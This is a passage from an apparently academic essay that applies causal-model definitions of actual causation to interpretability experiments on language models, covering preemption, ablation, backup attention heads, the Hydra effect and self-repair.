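Freezing the backup is therefore different from switching it off. If the experimenter set B to 0 without checking its original value, all three structures would give 0, just as they do when D and A are both missing. The experimenter therefore has to record B on the original run first. A recorded 0 already shows that this backup did not produce the refusal, but some third thing might have, and freezing B shows that it was the danger.

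The model also needs B as a variable. With only D, A and O, the equation would be O = D ∨ A for both preemption and overdetermination, and no experiment on those variables could distinguish the two cases.

A fourth possibility is that the rule produced the refusal and the danger was in reserve. Removals of Henson's kind could not separate this from preemption by the danger. To model it, we add a variable C for whether the danger route acts, with B = A, C = D ∧ ¬B and O = B ∨ C. The results are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the same as the column for overdetermination. To separate this case from overdetermination, the experimenter has to remove A while freezing C. The refusal disappears if the danger was in reserve, because C was 0, and remains if the danger route was also acting, because C was 1. A full investigation of two candidate reasons therefore includes two freezing tests, one for each reason.

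### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used models of this kind to give a general definition of causation in 2001, and revised it in 2005. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The earlier versions tested whether Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy hadn't thrown. This changes something that actually happened, so the definitions needed further conditions to rule out false causes. Halpern's 2015 modification is simpler because it allows other variables only to be "frozen at their actual values".

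Under the modified definition, X = x is a cause of an outcome in a given model and context if it meets three conditions, where X may be one variable or several:

1. X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. There is a set W of other variables, and some other value x′ for X, such that the outcome would not occur if X were x′ and everything in W kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

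The second condition is the ordinary but-for test when W is empty and the freezing test when W contains the backup's action. For preemption, we take W to be B, hold it at its actual value of 0 and set D to 0. Then O = 0, so the danger caused the refusal. In the Suzy case, the variable corresponding to B is whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. If we hold fixed that it didn't and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw caused the bottle to break. No choice of W makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

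Under overdetermination, no choice of W makes the refusal depend on D alone. D and A have to change together, so the danger and the armed backup are each part of a joint cause. With an idle reason, A = 1 is a cause by itself. The third condition then excludes D = 1 from that cause, just as it excludes sneezing from the cause of a fire that a dropped cigarette started.

The verdict on overdetermination can change with the choice of variables. Halpern considers a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match both occurred and each was enough to start the fire. Suppose the model has separate variables for "lightning alone", "match alone" and "both". The first two are 0. If we freeze them at 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a full cause. Halpern regards this as a virtue, since we would include such variables only if we cared how the fire came about.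 Experimenters, however, need to freeze the component that can produce the refusal, because freezing a derived quantity such as "the rule acts alone" would make overdetermination look like preemption.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a loan decision. A bank checks the credit score of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Her credit score played no part, because nobody looked at it. But if she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and rejected her anyway, and if her score had been better, it would still have rejected her as a woman. So neither her gender nor her credit score passes the but-for test. Her case has the preemption equations, with her gender as D, her bad credit as A and a failed credit check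 as B. If we hold fixed that she never failed a check and change her gender, she gets the loan.

The definition requires only that some suitable set W exists, but the number of sets to try grows exponentially with the number of variables. Urbaniak and colleagues describe exact search as intractable beyond toy examples. Their method samples sets at random and averages the results, which gives a graded score and scales much further, though it can miss the sets that reveal a cause if they are rare. The method still has to hold variables fixed, because without that step it ranks Alice's credit above her gender. When the experimenter already knows the backup, as with the shop's privacy rule, there is one obvious set to try, but finding an unknown backup is a much larger problem.

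### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The legal scholar Richard Wright took a different route around the but-for test. On his NESS account (for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it was "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions". Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, puts this into structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation gives that outcome whatever values the other variables take. Then C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if there are other facts W = w such that:

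1. C = c and W = w both actually hold.
2. Together they are sufficient for E = e.
3. W = w is not sufficient without C = c.

C = c is a NESS-cause if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from it to E = e.

Under preemption, D = 1 is sufficient for the refusal by itself, and the empty set is not, so the danger is a direct NESS-cause. This test doesn't depend on what would have happened without the danger, so the backup doesn't affect the result. The armed backup is not a cause, because it could contribute only through B = 1, and B was 0.

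The plain NESS definition gives the wrong result when the backup acts. Suppose nobody has threatened the customer, and the rule produces the refusal. By the preemption equations, D = 0 together with A = 1 is sufficient for B = 1, while A = 1 alone is not. The absence of danger therefore NESS-causes the backup to act, which NESS-causes the refusal, so the definition implies that the assistant refused partly because the customer was safe. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) derives the same kind of result for a case in which one assassin doesn't shoot and a second assassin kills the victim. The first assassin's failure to shoot would count as a cause of the death, which Beckers calls absurd.

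Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, adds a condition about paths. C = c is a CNESS-cause of E = e if it NESS-causes E = e along some path, and there is another value c′ that would not NESS-cause E = e along that path or any part of it. In the case just described, the absence of danger leads to the refusal through B. It is not a CNESS-cause, because the presence of danger would have led to the refusal directly, and the direct path counts as part of the path through B. On the original run, the danger leads directly to the refusal. Its absence would have led there only through B, and that path is not part of the direct one, so the danger is a CNESS-cause even though the refusal would have occurred without it.

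The definitions give these verdicts on the danger, D = 1:

| Structure | But-for test | Modified Halpern-Pearl | NESS and CNESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Overdetermination | Not a cause | Part of a joint cause | Cause |
| Idle reason | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

The disagreement in the middle row makes little difference to which reasons count as operative, because on either view both the danger and the rule helped to produce the refusal.

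### Frankfurt's case in three equations

In the version of Frankfurt's case that Beckers models, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. Let SD be Smith's death, JP Jones's poisoning him, JS Jones's shooting him and BM Black's manipulation. The equations are:

SD = JP ∨ JS

JS = BM

BM = ¬JP

Jones poisons Smith, so JP = 1, BM = 0, JS = 0 and SD = 1. If we hold BM at 0 and remove the poisoning, Smith lives. The poisoning is a cause under NESS, CNESS and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Beckers notes that almost none of the large literature on such cases uses causal models, and that using them "reveals the causal structure to be entirely unproblematic".

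This is true of the question about what killed Smith. The model also makes Frankfurt's explanatory claim exact, since deleting Black leaves every other value in the actual situation unchanged. But most philosophers who dispute PAP already agreed about the cause. They disagree about whether Jones was free, and Beckers assumes an answer. His definition of responsibility has a control condition, which he takes to be met throughout. For AI systems, he counts any action that results from the program operating correctly as under the system's control.

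Writing the Jones case as equations does not settle the main disputes about it. In the equation BM = ¬JP, Black responds to Jones's failure to poison Smith, so he is a late intervener. Vihvelin could accept this model and still say that Jones was free to begin acting differently. Modelling an early intervener would require another variable for the prior sign, and the dilemma that Kane, Widerker and Ginet raised would then concern whether the sign determines JP. Alvarez could also accept the model, because it explains a death, and a man whom Black controls might bring about a death without performing an action. Beckers says that the usual cases, where Black would force the same action, have the same structure. Alvarez denies this, since on her view nothing Black does could set the variable for Jones's action to 1.

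Agreeing on the cause does not settle responsibility. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use essentially the same equations and also conclude that Jones caused the death. They measure his blameworthiness by how much more likely he thought his action made the death than some alternative would have, with an allowance for how much of a burden the alternative would have been to him. If he was certain that Black would succeed, the difference is zero and so is his blameworthiness, although he intended to kill Smith and did. Jones would be responsible in the same case under Beckers's definition, which has a different condition on what the agent believed.

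We also can't tell from the equations whether they fit the case. For example, when Widerker and Moya doubted Black's process in Bob's brain, they were in effect questioning whether B = A ∧ ¬D or B = A.

### Causes too many, and one too few

The definitions sometimes give unwanted results, which show where an experiment modelled on them could mislead. In a story from Halpern and Pearl, one man loads a second man's gun, the second man doesn't shoot, and a third man shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Loading the unused gun did not cause the death, and the modified definition gives that result. Beckers changes the story so that the third man shoots only because the second does not. The prisoner dies if (L ∧ S) ∨ T, where L is the loading, S is the second man's shot and T is the third man's, with T = ¬S.

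The loading and the second man's not shooting now form a joint cause. Changing L alone doesn't save the prisoner, and neither does changing S alone, because the second man would then fire a loaded gun. If both change, he fires an empty gun, the third man holds back, and the prisoner lives. Under NESS and CNESS the loading is still not a cause, because it could only have contributed together with a shot that was never fired, and this seems the better answer.

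The mistake comes from changing two variables together when one of them switches on a mechanism that was off. Freezing a variable doesn't cause it. If we remove the loading and hold the third man's shot at its actual value, the prisoner still dies, which is the correct result. Suppose the note about the threat matters only if a safety check reads it. The check did not run, and a default rule makes the assistant refuse whenever the check doesn't run. An experimenter who deletes the note and turns the check on will see the assistant give out the address, and might conclude that the note had contributed to the original refusal, even though nothing read it then.

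Freezing also has a counterexample, from Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch, and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train would have arrived either way, and the flip does not seem to be a cause of its arrival. But if the model has a variable for each track, we can hold fixed the fact that the train did not take the left-hand track and suppose the engineer leaves the switch alone. The train then takes neither track and does not arrive, so freezing counts the flip as a cause of the arrival.

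The railway has the same equations as the refusal. With the backup armed, B = ¬D, and the left-hand track corresponds to B. A definition based only on the equations therefore cannot count the danger as a cause without also counting the switch as one. Halpern answers that a train which avoids the left-hand track when the switch points that way is less normal than what actually happened, so we should disregard that situation. However, a backup that does nothing when the danger signal is missing is abnormal in much the same way, and if we disregarded that too, we could no longer count the danger as a cause of the refusal.

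A more helpful question is what the danger contributed to the route it was on. A railway switch selects the track but doesn't move the train, and a note about a threat could play the same role. Perhaps any note on an account sends the request to a stricter set of instructions, which refuse everything, while the ordinary instructions would have refused this request too. Holding the ordinary instructions inactive would then make the note look like the reason for the refusal. The experimenter could check by replacing it with a note about an unpaid bill. If the request still takes the stricter route, the assistant responded to the presence of a note, whatever it was about.

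Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to freezing on more general grounds. To test whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, we suppose that she doesn't throw and that Billy throws but misses. This is impossible under the model's equations, because Billy misses only if Suzy has already broken the bottle. Dyrkolbotn thinks we should treat Billy's miss directly as evidence that something blocked him. His principle is that "preemption requires proof", meaning that we should treat a possible cause as a cause unless some other variable shows that something blocked it.

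Dyrkolbotn's main example involves partial contributions, which are common in neural networks. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, Jane is not part of the cause of Bob's death if Julie could have given him nothing, since changing Julie's dose would have saved him. If Julie's only alternative was half a dose, Jane becomes part of a joint cause. It is hard to see why Jane's contribution should depend on what Julie might have done instead. Under Dyrkolbotn's principle, Jane contributed in both cases because nothing blocked her poison. If a danger signal supplies half the push needed for a refusal and a rule supplies all of it, we should likewise say the danger signal contributed, unless a record of the run shows that something suppressed it.

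The objection about impossible states also matters in practice, because a network that never combines a missing danger signal with a quiet backup may behave oddly when an experimenter forces it to. The result can also depend on which value is substituted. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where two methods, setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with values from other inputs, led to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Freezing at least uses a value that the network produced on the run in question.

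The modified definition can also miss a cause. Rosenberg and Glymour imagine a gang leader who orders his gang to join him in shooting someone. They all obey, and any one bullet would have been enough to kill. Nobody would have fired without the leader, so the death depends on him. The third condition then excludes the other shooters from the cause, which Rosenberg and Glymour find morally intolerable. CNESS counts every shooter. Similarly, a danger signal might produce a refusal directly and also activate a later component that would have been enough to produce it. Removing the danger would correctly identify the reason, but the later component would appear to have done nothing.

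### What a single ablation misses

Researchers who study the internals of language models mostly intervene by ablation. They replace a component's output with another value, such as zero, its average, or its value on a different input, and measure how much the model's answer changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that this practice inherits the counterfactual theory of causation and its known weaknesses, and so systematically misses redundant causes.

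Mueller illustrates overdetermination with two neurons that both raise the activity of a third. Either alone can bring it close to its maximum, so ablating one at a time has almost no effect, and a researcher might discard both. Mueller classifies two phenomena already found in language models as preemption: backup heads, which take over when other components fail, and the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one.

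Mueller's account of preemption seems inconsistent. If Suzy's rock had not hit the bottle, Billy's would have, so preventing the first cause does not prevent the effect. Yet Mueller also says that simple ablations would discover the first cause, and that only the second would stay hidden until someone had ablated the first. In the table, removing D under preemption leaves O at 1, so simple ablations should miss the first cause too.

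Both statements can be true if the backup is partial. Suppose the danger adds an amount k to the model's score for refusing, and that when the danger signal disappears, the backup restores a fraction r of this. If contributions simply add, then:

Drop in the score when D is ablated = (1 − r)k

Drop when D is ablated with B frozen = k

The difference between them, rk, is the backup's share. If k is 10 and r is 0.9, a single ablation measures an effect of 1, so the researcher learns that the danger matters but estimates its contribution at a tenth of its real size. If r is 1, the single ablation measures no effect. Mueller's claim that ablation identifies the preempting cause therefore holds only when the backup replaces less than the full contribution.

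Whether a backup fully replaces a reason depends on what the researcher measures. A drop in score from 10 to 9 may leave the refusal unchanged word for word, so a backup that only partly restores the score can fully restore the text. Someone with access to the scores can then detect a reason that a customer comparing two replies could not. Mueller points out that graded measurements do not remove the difficulty, partly because researchers usually choose a threshold and discard any component whose effect falls below it.

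*Representation in large language models* (2025) also argues that a component may have played a role even if altering it leaves behaviour unchanged, since the behaviour may have several sufficient causes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats overdetermination as a central problem for methods based on ablation, because it allows several incompatible explanations to fit the same network. It gives the Hydra effect as an instance, whereas Mueller calls that preemption and says that true overdetermination had not yet been found in large language models. In Mueller's view, the effects of components that do the same thing usually add together, so each component remains detectable. The label affects which reason counts as operative, because the later layers were part of the cause if they were already producing the answer, but not if they began to do so only after the ablation.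 Freezing them while ablating the earlier layer would show which was the case.

Mueller's second argument is that dependence at each link of a causal chain does not guarantee dependence across the whole chain. A researcher therefore can't avoid the problems above just by tracing a reason through the network one link at a time, from the note to the danger signal, then to a later component, and then to the refusal. In another example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking, but the boulder did not save the hiker's life. Chaining NESS-causes together would imply that it did. CNESS avoids this conclusion, because without the boulder the hiker would have survived by a more direct path.

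Mueller recommends ablating components in combination, using a greedy search that adds one component at a time because a large network has too many combinations to test. Mueller also recommends injecting activity as well as removing it. The researcher starts from an input that does not produce the behaviour, switches on one component, and checks whether the behaviour appears. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that standard methods can omit redundant paths when either path alone is enough to produce the behaviour, and that combining removal with injection recovers them.

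Injection finds whatever can produce the behaviour, which makes it useful for mapping a network but less useful for deciding which reason was operative. Under preemption, starting with D = A = 0, switching on either D or A alone produces a refusal, although the backup never acted on the original run.

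## Self-repair in language models after a component is removed

Mueller's two examples of preemption in language models, backup heads and the Hydra effect, are cases of self-repair, in which later components of a network offset the loss of an ablated one. Researchers discovered self-repair by accident while ablating components to find out what each one did. It is the best-studied kind of backup inside a network, but most of the studies measure components, and drawing conclusions about reasons from them requires a further argument.

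### A running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens, taking more from the tokens they attend to most. The second is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a large set of neurons that processes each token's numbers separately. GPT-2 small, the OpenAI model used in the first experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads in each.

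Heads and MLPs add their outputs to the list without overwriting it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the network rescales the total and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, the first token is about 2.7 times as probable as the second.

Because the final total is a sum, a researcher can calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output added to a token's logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define it as the change in the logit when a researcher alters the component and resets everything else to its value on the original run. Measuring it is therefore a freezing test that holds every later component fixed, not only a suspected backup. The total effect is the change in the logit when later components can change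 in response, so measuring it is an ordinary removal test.

The direct effect excludes what a component contributes through later components. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. In the shop's assistant, an early head that copied information about the threat might add nothing directly to the logit for "can't" and still be essential to the refusal.

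Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the usual average value. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of prompts. This removes what varies between the prompts and keeps what is constant. If a head always outputs some name, its average still indicates that a name comes next, but not which one. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output from a different prompt. The component really produces this value, but it brings in content from the other prompt, so McGrath and colleagues repeated each ablation with 15 alternatives. Choosing between these methods is like choosing whether to delete the note about the threat or replace it with a different note.

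### The backup name movers

Wang and colleagues wanted to explain how GPT-2 small fills in a missing name. In a typical prompt, Mary and John have gone to a shop, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The model gives the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such prompts. The logit difference averages 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

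They traced this to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that one name, John, occurs twice. Others use this to steer a final group of heads away from John. The final group consists mainly of three name-mover heads, which attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

To check that they had found all the name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three together. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now adding to the logit for Mary, and the researchers called the eight strongest of them backup name movers. On ordinary runs, four of these eight behaved much like the name movers, two copied both names equally, one favoured the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

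Testing whether a circuit can do the task alone doesn't show whether it includes the backups, because it doesn't need them until something fails. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, in which they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and compared the results. The circuit did well when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but a search for the worst cases found removals after which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference. So even with the eight backups included, the circuit did not account for everything the model does after heads are removed.

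### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to tolerate damage. McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind then found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

McGrath et al. (2023) gave a language model prompts that required it to recall a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played professionally. They then ablated one attention layer at a time. They expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because removing the layer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, for example, those in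 layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than they did in the intact model. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

The late MLPs also responded to the ablation. On an intact run, they often lowered the logit of the model's top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. When an ablated attention layer no longer raised that logit, these MLPs lowered it less.

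McGrath and colleagues measured both responses together over 1,209 prompts. For each attention layer, they fitted a straight line relating the layer's direct effect to the compensation that followed its ablation. For layer 23 of 32, the line accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation. The slope was below one for every layer after the thirteenth, so compensation there was incomplete. It was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. A researcher who ablated one of these layers and looked only at the output would see about 30% of its direct contribution.

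Almost all of the response to ablating layer 23, the most regular compensation in the study, came from weaker erasure rather than from another attention layer taking over.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acted in the intact model is responsible for an output in such a network, or the layers that compensate after its removal. They suggest that Halpern's work on actual causation, the source of the freezing test, might help answer this.

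### How much comes back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in ordinary text, ablating single heads in several families of model. They define it as follows, where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Without self-repair, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

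Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in every model family they tested, especially in later layers. It was usually partial, since ablating a repaired head still lowered the logit on average. The amount of repair varied widely, even for a single head, which might be almost fully repaired on one token and hardly at all on the next. On some tokens the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the change in the logit. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Models also tolerate having whole layers swapped, and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) counts this tolerance as self-repair.

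One finding was especially odd. Some heads in the last layer of Pythia models showed repair, although these models have no heads or MLPs after them that could respond. All that remains is the final rescaling, called LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size. If S is that number on the original run and S′ is the number after the ablation, then for a head in this position:

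Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Components that favour the same answer tend to push the stream in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the total smaller. S′ is then less than S, and the rescaling therefore enlarges everything that is left. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributed 0.5 of this, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 9.5, which the rescaling raises to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The rescaling has made up nearly two fifths of the loss, even though every other component produces the same output as before.

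Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to rescaling, but this is a rough estimate. They calculated the repair due to rescaling as a share of the head's direct effect, using only the 2% of tokens where that effect was largest, and limited each value to between 0 and 100%. Without these steps, extreme values made the averages meaningless. They present the result more as evidence that the mechanism exists than as a measure of its size.

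Their broader worry is that ablation puts a network into states that no prompt would produce, which may cause some of the apparent repair. An experimenter can partly control for this by holding the rescaling at its original value. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that doing so made backup heads easier to detect, so rescaling doesn't account for them. It also reports that removing the three main heads revealed the backups with a score of about 0.94, where chance is 0.5. Removing other sets of three heads did as much damage but scored only 0.40, so the backups were responding to the loss of particular heads and not to damage in general.

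### Components that push the other way

Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to individual MLP neurons. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head by subtracting 0.7. If an experimenter ablates the head, the neuron stops subtracting, which Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure, and the logit falls by only 0.3. By the definition above, self-repair is 0.7. But the head and the neuron together added only 0.3 on the original run, so the drop accurately measures their joint contribution. Nothing has taken the head's place, so this kind of self-repair is not preemption.

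A few neurons could account for much of this self-repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. This neuron often differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. The researchers therefore could not freeze the same set of repairing neurons every time.

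McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain in detail how one attention head produces a similar effect. The head is number 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, and Wang and colleagues had already noticed that it pushed against the correct name. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already occurred in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
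2. The head attends to the earlier occurrence of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's logit, which makes another continuation, such as "war", more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested this account by deleting everything the head did apart from these steps. The remaining steps preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. The test used general text, so the account applies beyond sentences about Mary and John.

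In those sentences, the name movers predict "Mary", which has occurred before, so the head lowers the logit for "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. If an experimenter ablates the name movers, the head has less to suppress. This head and a similar one in layer 11 account for 39% of the self-repair in the later heads. The backup name movers, which raise the logit for "Mary", attend less to her name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are ablated. A single ablation produces both kinds of repair, and an experimenter cannot tell from the output alone how much is due to each.

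It is less clear why a network should have heads that can replace others. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would reward tolerance of damage even without dropout. Rushing and Nanda favour the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers each improve on a guess at the next token, and several heads can do the same job. The earliest one does it, and its output keeps later heads from repeating it. If an experimenter ablates that head, that output is missing, so a later head does the job.

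There is some evidence for this hypothesis. The backup name movers copy names on ordinary text, so they are not purely spares. Rushing and Nanda also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributed less when they added its own output to its input, as if the job were already done. But the network does not seem to compensate for the loss of heads with very basic jobs, such as attending to the previous token, and the hypothesis probably covers only some of what a network does.

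### A head is not a reason

In the name task, the model answers "Mary" because the sentence has already mentioned John twice. This repetition is the closest thing in the task to an operative reason. Earlier heads detect it, and the name movers only copy the answer to the output. When backup name movers replace the original ones, the information about the repeated name is still in the residual stream and presumably still determines which name the backups copy. If so, the answer has the same reason as before, although different heads produce it. The replacement doesn't show that the reason had a backup, because the reason was never removed.

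In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the repetition cue by adding a sentence that mentioned Mary again, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave "John" the higher logit in 23% of cases. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the difference was 3.64, so the added text alone did not cause the drop.

In the same model and on the same task, ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 5%, while removing the consideration they acted on reduced it by about 65%. A component can therefore have an excellent backup even when the reason behind it has a poor one. The model still favoured Mary in most of the altered sentences, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to fully understand why.

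To show that a reason has a backup, an experimenter would first need evidence that the ablated activity carried a particular consideration and that the network used it. They would then need to find out what restored the output. If it was a different consideration, the first reason had a backup in the relevant sense. But rescaling or weaker suppression could also restore the output, and neither need involve a second reason. The network might also have recomputed the original consideration. Suppose an experimenter blanks out the danger signal in one layer of the shop's assistant. The note is still in the prompt, so a later layer might compute the danger from it again. The assistant would then still refuse because of the danger, and the experimenter would have failed to remove that reason.

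### Removing a consideration from inside the network

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, show a similar effect. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports experiments that deleted the internal representation of a concept on which the answer depended. In the looped model Ouro, deleting the concept throughout the computation left 71% of answers unchanged. Deleting it only during the second loop left every answer unchanged, because the later loops derived it again. When the experimenters deleted a broader part of the network's state, the later loops did not restore it. McGrath and colleagues had asked whether the Hydra effect extends from logits to the information a network represents, and in this model it does. But the later loops restored the same concept, so these results don't show that the model had a second, backup reason for its answer.

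Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied a decision more directly by asking four models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of its preference for the right verdict. When they disturbed these neurons, many later neurons offset the loss. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate would suggest. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a single mechanism does explain self-repair.

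The neurons for "true" and "false" encode the model's verdict. If a model judges it true that Honus Wagner played baseball, its reason would be something it recalls about Wagner, and disturbing those neurons does not affect that recollection. The compensation therefore preserves a conclusion the model has already reached, much as the backup name movers preserve the choice of Mary.

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2025) found that some internal features involved in refusing harmful requests are inactive on an ordinary run and become active when other features are removed. Some of these relate to harm, but many seem to concern punctuation or programming, and those are hard to see as alternative reasons for refusing.

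*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) comes closer to identifying the consideration behind a refusal. The experimenter takes pairs of matched requests that call for opposite judgments, transfers part of the model's internal activity from one request to the other, and measures how far the model's refusal and its moral judgment shift. In OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, transferring a broad range of moral content reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgment but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Refusal in this model seems to depend mainly on whether the request is harmful, although 42 pairs are too few for a precise comparison. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79% for judgment and 85% for refusal, so the two models may refuse the same request on different grounds.

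One of the Llama results could easily be mistaken for self-repair. When Reblitz-Richardson added harmful content to the activity at layer 16, the model moved towards refusing. Removing harmful content at the same layer had no measurable effect, but removing it in earlier layers reduced refusal. The removal at layer 16 came too late because the refusal was already determined by then. An output can therefore stay the same even in a network with no backup, because the reason had its effect before it was removed. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the removal at successively earlier layers.

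None of these experiments removes one consideration from a decision and then identifies another that takes over. The shop's assistant would be a reasonable case to try this on. The experimenter would need a way to measure both the danger and the privacy rule in the network's activity. They would blank out the danger in every layer from the first one where it appears, so that no later layer could restore it, and hold the rescaling at its original value. If the assistant still refused, they would check whether the privacy rule contributed more to the refusal than in the original run, and then run the freezing test on the rule.

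## Whether the repairing components are dormant or already active

Freezing holds a backup at the value it had on the original run, so the result depends on what that value was. A later component that stayed dormant until an earlier one failed would resemble Frankfurt's Black, who waits and never has to act. One that was already active would be more like the second process in Bob's brain, as Widerker and Moya interpreted it. Researchers have mostly assumed that the repairing components are dormant. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe backup heads as components that don't normally do the task but "jump into action" when something disrupts the others. Two studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions.

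### Heads that matter more once others are gone

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, treats backups as dormant. Its main experiments use GPT-2 small and the missing-name task, where three name-mover heads copy the right name to the output. In the intact model, the logit of the right name exceeded that of the other name by 2.57 on average. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, while removing them and the eight known backups lowered it by 1.30. Removing the backups therefore lowered the margin by 1.02 when the name movers were already gone, compared with 0.30 when they were still in place.

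Conditional co-ablation searches for heads with this pattern. The experimenter chooses a primary set S, here the three name movers, and ablates each remaining head u twice, once in the intact model and once with S already removed. If E(u) is the size of the first effect and E(u | S) the size of the second, then:

score(u) = E(u | S) − E(u)

E measures how far the ablation shifts the model's probabilities over its whole vocabulary, so the experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer. Even an important head scores zero if it matters equally in both conditions.

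The method achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.941, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. With the wrong primary sets, this fell to about 0.40. The best of the attribution methods tested for comparison, which estimate each head's importance in the intact model, reached 0.665. Ranking heads by E(u | S) without the subtraction gave 0.758. Only four of the top eight heads were known backups, so the top of the ranking is less impressive than 0.941 might suggest.

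The experimenters also froze heads at their original outputs after removing the name movers. With no heads frozen, removing the name movers lowered the margin by 0.28. Freezing the eight known backups increased that drop by 0.57, to 0.85. Freezing the method's own top eight increased it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads increased it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. A larger increase does not mean the heads were better chosen. Freezing eight heads that tend to be active at the same time as the name movers increased the drop by 1.97, but removing those heads reproduced the effect of removing the known backups less closely.

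The backups account for only about half of the repair. The name movers directly added 2.52 to the margin. Removing them raised the direct contribution of the eight backups from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16, some of which presumably comes from weaker suppression of the right name. The backups were not fully dormant, because they already contributed 0.57 on the original run.

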